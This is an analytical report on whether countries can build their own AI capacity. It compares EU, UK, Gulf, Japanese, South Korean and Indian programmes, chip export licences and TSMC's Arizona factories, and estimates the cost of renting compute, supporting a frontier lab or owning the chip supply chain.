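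eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that four AI gigafactory projects can each get up to €500 million from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each. The EU would therefore contribute at most €5 billion, and member states would add their own money. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers for the EU, expects this arrangement to attract more than €20 billion of private money. Most of the public funds will come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

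Bids for the programme were originally due on November 12, 2026, but some governments needed more time to approve their share of the budget. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of December 3, 2026 for one group of projects and February 4, 2027 for the other. Sites are supposed to open within 18 months of selection, so even the first are unlikely to run before the second half of 2028.

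The plan is also modest by US standards. An earlier version called for about 100,000 processors at each site. If all seven sites reached that size, they would have 700,000 processors and use 0.9 to 1.3 gigawatts, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site already has about 550,000 processors.

Most of those processors will be American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, according to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre. Some in the industry object more to American cloud companies than to American chips. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler holds a dominant position.

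Europe has public supercomputers in service, including JUPITER in Germany, and 19 smaller "AI factories" that are open or in preparation. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports that the consortium can use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The consortium has not released the model yet.

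### Mistral and ASML

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the closest thing Europe has to an independent frontier lab. ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion round, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). A year later, Samsung, the investment firm PSG and an EU-backed fund led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about as much on compute each month as Mistral raised in that round.

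*Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Mistral has one data centre running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. The company eventually wants to rely entirely on its own capacity. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) describes the seven-bank loan that pays for the Paris site's Nvidia chips.

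Mistral also raises money from customers before it builds data centres. Customers who buy "European Compute Units" commit to about five years of computing, with no early exit, and can spend the units once the capacity exists. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders, but customers take the risk that the data centre is late. Mistral is aiming for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, and almost none of it existed in August, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026).

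ASML, which owns part of Mistral, is among the first five buyers of its computing. Stanciuc argues that an order from an investor is weaker evidence about the wider market. Another of the five, Caisse des Dépôts, is a French state institution. ASML's purchases differ from Nvidia's deals because ASML sells nothing to Mistral and cannot book its own investment as revenue. Nvidia fits the circular pattern better because it both invests in Mistral and supplies its GPUs.

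Europe supplied lithography machines, public supercomputers and skilled researchers, and bought the accelerators from a US designer that has them made in Taiwan. The result is a real business in Mistral, which expected its annual recurring revenue to pass €1 billion by the end of 2026. Several other governments base their own models on its downloadable ones. But Mistral's models are not at the frontier. By CNAS's count, companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

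### The United Kingdom sold its best assets early

Foreign companies have bought two British firms that would be valuable to any national AI plan. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. DeepMind's researchers in London still help build Gemini, so the UK has people who can make a frontier model, but Gemini belongs to a US company.

In August 2024 the UK's new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the supercomputer in June 2025 with up to £750 million, and a month later it promised in its Compute Roadmap to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The largest UK machine running at the time was Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth of the number the EU first planned for a single gigafactory.

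Private companies promised much more. In September 2025 the British neocloud Nscale announced a site in Loughton, near London, with about 23,000 Nvidia GPUs for Microsoft. It also announced Stargate UK, a project that would start with up to 8,000 GPUs for OpenAI. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Nvidia both supplies Nscale and owns shares in it. Even a completed site would therefore be British mainly in its location and operator. It would use US chips, and a US company would decide which models run on them.

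### The Gulf states need licences more than money

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had cheap energy and some of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, but both countries lacked permission to buy advanced AI chips. Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence to send them these chips, partly because it feared that China would get access.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration proposed a general rule that would let eighteen close allies buy AI chips freely and cap sales to most other countries. The Trump administration cancelled it in May, before its main obligations took effect, and negotiated with countries one at a time. That month the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

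The licences have covered far fewer chips than the plans require. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi state company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. By Woodward and Rogoyski's power figures, 35,000 of these chips would need around 50 or 60 megawatts, a little over 1% of the planned campus's power capacity. Microsoft has separate licences for chips that it owns and runs in the UAE.

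Washington attached conditions to this access. The UAE accepted US security rules and limits on its cooperation with China, and agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in the company. Data centres in the Gulf are also exposed to attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

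Humain plans to spend over $100 billion on 2,200 megawatts of capacity, most of which is still a target. The plan works out to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the industry's usual estimate.

The UAE has produced capable models but not a lasting competitor. Its Falcon 180B led a popular ranking of open models in September 2023, then fell behind. In 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, one of the country's best-known models, which they built on Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE had promised to keep its US chips away from China, but it still relied on a Chinese company's model.

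### Japan backs a foundry at home and a lab abroad

Japan already had leading suppliers of wafers, chemicals and chipmaking equipment, but its chipmakers had stopped competing to make the most advanced processors. Eight large companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to compete again. They put in only ¥7.3 billion between them, and the state has supplied most of the money since. Private support has grown, and in February 2026 Rapidus raised about ¥168 billion from 32 companies.

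The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus licensed its 2-nanometre process from the US company IBM and bought EUV machines from ASML. It showed a working prototype transistor in July 2025 and plans volume production in 2027. The ¥2.9 trillion of planned public support is worth less than $20 billion, under a third of what TSMC is spending on new capacity in 2026.

TSMC also began with state money and borrowed technology, but it had few rivals. Rapidus has to win customers from an established supplier. The current shortage of advanced wafers helps Rapidus because customers want a second source, but it has not yet sold any mass-produced AI accelerators. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will own part of the supply chain that the EU, the UK and the Gulf states have to buy from abroad.

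SoftBank has sent most of its AI money to the United States. It put $30 billion into OpenAI's round of early 2026, as much as Nvidia did, and backs the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease. In Japan it had a little over 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in mid-2025. Late that year the Japanese press reported that the government would offer about ¥1 trillion over five years for a large domestic model, with SoftBank among the developers. For now, Japan has useful models for its own language but no frontier lab.

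### South Korea has the memory and the strongest public model programme

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that every leading accelerator needs. The country still has to import the accelerators, including some that contain memory it exported to Taiwan a few months earlier. Its position in memory probably helped it secure Nvidia's promise in October 2025 to deliver more than 260,000 GPUs over several years to the government and four Korean groups, including Samsung and SK.

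South Korea's government runs its programme to develop AI models as a competition. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams and gave them chips, data and money, with regular tests to eliminate the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen although the rules required teams to build their models from scratch.

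SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters and is free to download. CNAS reports that the company trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s that it had bought itself, which comes to 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. DeepSeek, an efficient Chinese lab, trained at a similar scale for V3, which it released a year earlier. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with similar calculating speed.

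The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked another entry, LG's K-EXAONE, seventh among the world's open-weight models in January 2026. No other government programme outside the United States and China has clearly done better for the money. But the leading closed models were still well ahead, and K-EXAONE also ran on Nvidia's chips.

### India subsidises the user

India had many engineers and a huge domestic market, but no advanced chip factory and few accelerators. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, private companies buy GPUs and offer access to them at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups and researchers. The government avoids owning equipment that soon loses value, and the companies have a reason to keep it in use.

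The start-up Sarvam received the largest early award, the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months. The computing was worth about ₹2.5 billion ($29 million), of which the state paid just under ₹1 billion. If used continuously, the chips would provide nearly 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported for V3. This comparison overstates Sarvam's advantage, because its allowance had to cover failed experiments and several models, while DeepSeek counted only the final training. Still, it suggests that a lack of compute was not the only thing that kept India from the frontier.

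Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026 that is strongest in Indian languages. Woodward and Rogoyski say India aims to make AI useful in schools and health services rather than to match the leading labs. By that standard, India's programme has achieved something with little money.

Public money for the IndiaAI Mission has arrived slowly. India budgeted ₹20 billion for it in 2025–26 and later cut the estimate to ₹8 billion. The whole mission is worth about $1.25 billion, while Google has promised $15 billion for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam and Microsoft $17.5 billion across the country. Most of the new AI capacity in India may therefore belong to US cloud providers.

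### Does a data centre at home give a country control?

CNAS argues that a national data centre only "shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". Of the infrastructure projects CNAS tracks, 45% use GPUs supplied by Nvidia and about half involve at least one US company. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about the "sovereign AI" packages that the US government now helps US firms sell. The buyer decides how to configure the system, but the chips, models and cloud remain under US control.

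Supporters of domestic capacity answer that this is a different kind of dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish a service run by a foreign company from a model that a country has downloaded and can run under its own law. Fable 5 stopped within hours, whereas a GPU that a country has already bought keeps working if its supplier stops selling. The next table applies this distinction to three hypothetical US orders.

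| What the country uses | US blocks the model | US stops its cloud companies serving the country | US stops chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US lab's model on a US cloud | stops | stops | continues |
| A downloaded model on a US-run cloud inside the country | continues | stops | continues, with little growth |
| A downloaded model on domestically owned Nvidia chips | continues | continues | continues until the chips wear out |

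On this reasoning, a cloud's operator matters more than its location. Abu Dhabi's government cloud keeps data inside the emirate but runs on Oracle's platform, so it belongs in the second row. Isambard-AI and Mistral's Paris site belong in the third. Storing data domestically also does little to stop foreign courts from demanding it. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain data the company held in France.

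The option in the third row costs much less than a frontier lab, but the country has to accept weaker models. In late 2026, the best downloadable models were several months behind the best closed ones, and most came from China. The Chinese government could stop their release, and press reports in July suggested that the US government was considering limits on their use. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawful copies of the models they rely on, along with the machines to run them.

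The US also keeps its influence over chips that other countries already own. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, even a data centre that already has its Nvidia chips can lose future supplies. That threat is serious because accelerators age within a few years, although the existing machines would keep running. Domestic ownership gives a country time to find another supplier, but CNAS finds it hard to imagine a project outside China that could do without US technology altogether.

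Brookings (2026), another US think tank, concludes that countries should manage their dependence because none can escape it. A country can do this more easily if it supplies something that others need. The United States depends on South Korean memory and Dutch lithography, so cutting off either country would also hurt US companies. But this protection has limits, since US pressure helped keep ASML's EUV machines out of China.

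## What a country would need, part by part

Each country that has tried to build its own AI industry has lacked something different. The UAE had money but needed US export licences. Britain had the researchers but let a US company buy the lab that employed them. A frontier lab needs at least eight things at once, and having extra of one does little to make up for lacking another.

The table sizes each part for a lab with 5 gigawatts of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The building times are rough judgements based on recent projects, and the sums of money come from the estimate further down.

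| Requirement | What a 5-gigawatt lab needs | Time to build | Who has it now | Can money alone buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital that tolerates loss | about $250 billion over five years | a year or two for a state fund, decades for a venture industry | United States, Gulf states, some Japanese investors | mostly, but not skill in choosing companies |
| Paying customers | about $83 billion of sales a year | three to five years at best | mainly US labs | no |
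| Data centres and operators | 5 gigawatts | two to three years per site, once it has power | United States, China | yes |
| Electricity and grid connections | 44 terawatt-hours a year | about five years where the grid is full | China, Gulf states | partly |
| Access to chips | about 3 million Nvidia GB300s | months to years | US companies and buyers that Washington accepts | no |
| Chip factories | processors, memory and packaging | four to five years each, longer for a new company | Taiwan, South Korea, partly the United States | no |
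| Skilled people | thousands of researchers, engineers and technicians | five to ten years to train | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, China | partly |
| Law that lenders trust | leases and collateral that courts will enforce for 20 years | decades | United States, Britain, much of western Europe | no |

### Capital and customers

US companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, or 83% of the world total, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. China came second with $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom third with $5.9 billion. France, Canada, India and Germany each attracted about $4 billion. California alone accounted for $218 billion of the US total, The Next Web (2026) reported.

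These figures count investment by the company's location, not the investor's. Japanese AI companies attracted only $1.1 billion in 2025, yet SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI a few months later. Japan has at least one investor willing to risk that much on AI, but few companies at home that it wants to back on that scale.

The figures also leave out state funds, which matter most in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, so including it would narrow the gap with the United States only slightly. According to Stanford HAI, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. That is 7% of what private investors put in during 2025 alone.

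A government with a large sovereign wealth fund could match a big private funding round within a year or two. It would find it harder than venture investors do to drop companies that disappoint, because officials who close a failing national project have to explain the loss to voters. South Korea's contest between model developers is one of the few public programmes designed from the start to allow for such failures.

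Customers are harder to get than capital. People in many countries already use AI heavily. Stanford HAI puts the share of the population using generative AI at 61% in Singapore and 54% in the UAE, compared with 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. But a lab with 5 gigawatts costs about $83 billion a year to run. To cover that with $20 monthly subscriptions, the lab would need about 346 million subscribers, roughly the population of the United States.

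Businesses pay more than individuals, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by use. Even so, a lab in a mid-sized country would have to sell abroad almost from the start, competing with US models its customers already use. Its government could promise to be the first large buyer. But if public agencies would not otherwise want the service, that promise is a subsidy and gives little evidence of demand.

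### Data centres, electricity and chips

Data centres are the easiest physical requirement to buy, because hyperscalers and neoclouds are in the business of building and running them. The five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) also probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. OpenAI, with 1.9 gigawatts, used 10% to 15%. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show.

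A country that wants to rent could therefore find capacity that the leading labs have not taken. Epoch AI warns that this may change, and gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute and expand a third faster than the total each year, which gives them about 80% within five years. But the example assumes that world compute triples every year, so everyone else would still have dozens of times more compute at the end than at the start. Other renters would be in real trouble only if the two labs kept growing while the total slowed down. Epoch AI thinks a slowdown is likely within a few years, because spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

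Electricity is a harder limit. One gigawatt of data centres running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours. That would add 6% to demand in a country that uses 150 terawatt-hours a year, and about 2% in one that uses 500. Five gigawatts would add 29% and about 9%.

A country that can pay for power stations and lines may still face conflicts with other users of the grid. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes several recent examples. Ireland's regulator adopted a special policy for connecting data centres because their demand was affecting the security of the electricity system. In parts of London, a shortage of electrical capacity has delayed new housing. Ohio introduced separate charges for data centres so that they carry more of the risk of the equipment installed for them. US power plants typically wait about five years for a connection, so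 spare capacity at an old industrial site gives a country an advantage that a richer one can't buy quickly.

Access to chips depends on the US government as well as on Nvidia. Five gigawatts would power about 3 million GB300 chips, roughly 90 times the 35,000 that the government licensed for the UAE's G42 in November 2025. A close ally may not need a licence, but it would still have to wait behind companies that paid for memory and wafers years in advance.

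### People and law

A rich buyer can hire famous researchers quickly, as Meta did in 2025 with very large pay packages. Other countries may also find it easier to keep their own researchers. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year.

Chip factories need many more people. The US chip industry's trade association has projected that 67,000 of the jobs the industry creates between 2023 and 2030, or 58%, will go unfilled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Thirteen of the first 19 companies to receive awards under the act, a 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories, also got money for training, but this came to only $293 million, about 1% of the total awarded.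 Even with such money, universities and technical colleges need years to train experienced engineers.

Lenders charge more or refuse to lend if they doubt that courts will enforce leases and let them seize collateral. One gigawatt of data center capacity costs roughly $50 billion, and on a loan of that size each extra percentage point of interest adds $500 million a year. A government can let lenders write their contracts under English or New York law, but local courts and police still decide whether a lender can take the building.

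Even the United States has changed signed terms. In August 2025 the government converted Intel's CHIPS Act award into a 9.9% stake and removed the project milestones that Intel had not yet met. The stake's value rose from $8.9 billion to $44.6 billion by July 2026. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could later void the arrangement. Lenders would worry much more about a country with a shorter record of keeping its contracts.

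### What it took to move chipmaking to Arizona

The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. The CHIPS Act offered $39 billion to reverse the decline, along with a tax credit that Congress later raised from 25% to 35% of spending on factories and equipment. Its best-known project is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC chose the city in 2020, two years before the act, and has since raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $265 billion.

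President Trump put the figure at $365 billion at a ceremony on December 4, 2026. TSMC then said it had not added to the $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Most of the factories are still years from making chips.

| Plant | Process | First target for production | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nanometres | 2024 | in volume production since late 2024 |
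| Second factory | 3 nanometres | 2026 | building finished in 2025; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nanometres and below | end of the decade | under construction; equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fifth factory | not announced | none | construction began on December 4 |
| First packaging plant | advanced packaging | none | early construction |

Chen (2026) gives the equipment date for the third factory in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* and reports that the first factory now contributes to profits. TSMC couldn't find enough people to install the first factory's advanced equipment, and in 2023 it postponed full production from 2024 to 2025 (Fortune, 2024). Local unions opposed its plan to bring in workers from Taiwan until the two sides reached an agreement that December. TSMC now says volume production began in late 2024, so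 the delay was shorter than the company had expected.

The City of Phoenix says the factory's share of working chips is comparable to Taiwan's. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the factory in 2026, although one device can contain several of them. But the factory's process is a generation too old for Nvidia's Rubin, which needs a 3-nanometre one, so Phoenix can't make Rubin's processors before the second half of 2027.

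Even then, much of the work would remain in Asia. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. It is building one of the world's largest packaging centres there, at Taibao, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. Amkor, a US packaging company with a CHIPS Act award, has delayed the opening of its own Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. AI processors made in Phoenix will therefore have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging before they become working accelerators, at least until packaging plants open in Arizona.

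Construction costs are another obstacle. TrendForce reports that Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, says they are four to five times as high in the United States as in Taiwan. The machines inside cost about the same anywhere, so if construction makes up a fifth of a factory's cost in Taiwan, building it in Arizona raises the total by 60% to 80%. Huang expects the overseas factories to take 2 to 3 percentage points off TSMC's gross margin at first and 3 to 4 later, according to TrendForce. TSMC can absorb that because its margin is 66%, but a new company without profitable factories in Taiwan couldn't.

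The tax credit probably contributed more to this than TSMC's award, which is worth up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans, a little over 4% of what the company plans to spend. TechSpot puts the cost of a 2-nanometre factory at $25 billion to $35 billion, so a 35% credit on a $30 billion factory could be worth up to $10.5 billion, nearly as much as the award for the whole site. The credit covers only factories that begin construction before December 31, 2026. TSMC began its fifth less than four weeks before that deadline, possibly because of it, though the company has not said so.

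The US government attributes the latest $100 billion to a trade agreement it reached with Taiwan in January 2026 (Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). Demand also mattered. TSMC had delayed its second factory to 2028, then brought it forward to 2027 because customers wanted more chips for AI. The subsidy probably helped get the first factories built, but it explains much less of the growth from $12 billion to $265 billion.

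Intel, which lacked enough customers, postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, and said in 2025 that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more. Micron delayed its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030, which the local government blamed on shortages of labour and supplies.

By April 2026, companies had received $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion in direct awards under the act, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Intel got $7.9 billion of that, largely because its new terms counted money it had already spent. All the other companies together had received about $5.2 billion. They had completed 24 milestones, about half on or before the expected date and all before the final deadline. The government has also cancelled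 or paused its awards for research on packaging, the stage of chip production where the United States most depends on Asia.

According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity once the announced factories are finished. But the United States was already home to Apple, Nvidia and AMD, all TSMC customers, and had enough influence over Taiwan to negotiate the expansion. A smaller country offering the same subsidy would lack both those customers and that influence.

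### What three levels of ambition would cost

This estimate covers three aims: renting one gigawatt of foreign chips, supporting a lab with five gigawatts, and owning the whole supply chain. It uses current US prices and ignores inflation, interest and tax.

For rent, it assumes $13 billion per gigawatt per year, which covers the chips, the site, electricity and the operator's profit. Oracle's contract with OpenAI, which Stanford HAI lists as $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts over five years, works out to $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI's actual spending in 2025 was similar. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during the year, an average of about 1.25, and Epoch AI cites reports that it spent $16 billion on cloud compute. That is $12.8 billion per gigawatt.

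The lab pays the same rent for each gigawatt. It starts with 1 gigawatt and adds another each year. Its spending on staff and everything else grows in proportion, reaching $18 billion in the fifth year, about what Anthropic spent at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Over five years, the lab spends $195 billion on compute and $54 billion on the rest.

Building the whole chain takes ten years and results in 5 gigawatts of domestically made chips in domestic data centres. The figures for memory, packaging, machines and design are assumptions with little direct evidence.

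| Part of the chain | Assumption | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Processor factories | three, one for each new process, at $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Memory factories | two, at the same price | $60 billion |
| Packaging plants | two, at $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Lithography, other machines, materials and design software | $10 billion a year | $100 billion |
| Accelerator design and programming tools | $2 billion a year | $20 billion |
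| Data-centre sites | 5 gigawatts at $15 billion | $75 billion |
| Making the first set of chips and servers | 5 gigawatts at $7 billion, a fifth of the usual price | $35 billion |
| Total | | $390 billion |

The last item is cheap because the country has already paid for the factories and no outside chip designer takes a margin.

A mid-sized economy like Poland's produces about $1 trillion a year, and a large one like Germany's produces about $5 trillion. If each government spends 45% of output, the public budgets to compare these sums with are $450 billion and $2.25 trillion a year.

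| Aim | Cost per year | Share of the mid-sized budget | Share of the large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 1 gigawatt | $13 billion | 3% | 0.6% |
| Support a lab, once it has 5 gigawatts | $83 billion | 18% | 4% |
| Build the whole chain | $39 billion for ten years | 9% | 2% |
| Build the chain and support the lab on rented chips | $122 billion | 27% | 5% |

The mid-sized country could afford to rent a gigawatt, but doing so would be a major decision. If the country spends 2% of its output on defence, the rent equals about two-thirds of its defence budget. The rent is also more than twice the private AI investment that British companies attracted in 2025.

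The chain looks cheaper per year than the lab, but it supplies almost no compute until the end of the decade. A country that wanted a frontier lab in the meantime would have to pay for both, as in the last row. The $390 billion is closer to a minimum than a forecast. TSMC alone is spending more than $60 billion on new capacity in 2026, and China's three national chip funds, with about $98 billion, have not produced a working replacement for ASML's EUV machines. If everything cost twice as much, the chain alone would take 17% of the mid-sized budget. Even then the country might not succeed, because the estimate includes ten years of lithography research that may not work.

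All these costs are before revenue. A country that rents a gigawatt and resells half of it to local companies at cost pays a net $6.5 billion a year. The net cost of a lab could vary much more. By one estimate, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money before its IPO because customers paid for the rest, while a lab whose models nobody bought could lose nearly all of its $249 billion. The government can limit that loss by paying in stages, as venture investors do, but only if the compute contracts also let the lab stop early, which Anthropic's largest contracts don't.

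### Four strategies

Advocates of self-sufficiency worry about losing an input altogether, which the Fable 5 order made easy to imagine. Akimitsu compares where critical minerals lie with where companies refine them, and the results are somewhat encouraging for these advocates. Known reserves are spread more evenly among countries than mining is, and refining is the most concentrated step. Gallium, which China almost monopolises, is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. The concentration comes from past investment in processing, so new investment could reduce it.

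This is a good argument for gallium, because a country can add a refinery at modest cost. It is much weaker for advanced chips. ASML's monopoly also comes from past investment, but that investment took 17 years and depended on suppliers in several countries. Self-sufficiency makes most sense for a country that expects others to cut it off, as China does. A country with reliable suppliers would spend a decade and a large part of its budget to get worse chips than it can already buy.

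Specialising in one indispensable stage costs far less than building the whole chain. ASML spent a little over €6 billion on EUV research, about a sixth of the annual cost in the whole-chain estimate above. A successful specialist earns export revenue, and a foreign government that harms it also harms its own companies. Akimitsu's argument that control of an input gives power over everything made from it applies to the Dutch and South Korean positions as much as to China's.

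But countries have rarely chosen such positions in advance. Taiwan backed contract chipmaking when hardly anyone thought it had a market, and its investment in biotechnology achieved little. A country that specializes also finds its power hard to use. The Netherlands could stop exporting lithography machines, but doing so would damage its own most valuable company and encourage customers to fund a rival. Specializing also doesn't provide compute, which is why South Korea still imports its accelerators.

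Countries could spread the cost by pooling their money. If five mid-sized economies shared the lab in the estimate, each would pay about $17 billion a year, or 4% of its budget, and the lab would have five home markets. Allies could also combine the stages of the chip supply chain that each already has. Dutch lithography, German optics, Japanese materials and South Korean memory already make up a good part of the chain. Several of the best arguments for self-sufficiency are stronger for such a group than for any single country.

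However, governments find it hard to share, because each wants the data centre, the jobs and the contracts on its own territory. The EU has more practice at joint spending than any other group of countries, but it still had to postpone the bids for its gigafactories because some members needed more time to approve their share. The partners would also have to agree in advance on who gets the compute during a shortage, and on what happens if one of them elects a government that wants to leave.

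Buying access while keeping open-weight models in reserve is the cheapest option and the only one available immediately. The country would use the best foreign models for most work and, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise, keep downloaded models and its own machines for essential services. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt reserve would cost about $5 billion to build, around 1% of one year's budget in the mid-sized economy. It would hold more than 60,000 GB300-class chips, over four times as many GPUs as Mistral bought for its Paris site.

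This strategy relies on others, mostly Chinese companies, continuing to give their models away. Those models lag behind closed ones, which may matter a great deal in fields such as computer security. Without new chips, the reserve would also be far behind within five years, so it protects a country much better in a short dispute than in a long one.

For a mid-sized economy, buying access with a reserve is the best starting point, because it costs little and doesn't rule out a more ambitious strategy later. If the country already has a strong company at one of the narrow stages, supporting that company is likely to do more for its bargaining position than training a national model. A large economy can afford to support a lab, but it will probably need foreign customers and US-designed chips for at least a decade. Pooling is the only strategy that could give several mid-sized countries a share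 in a frontier lab at an affordable cost, but no group of allies has yet built one together.
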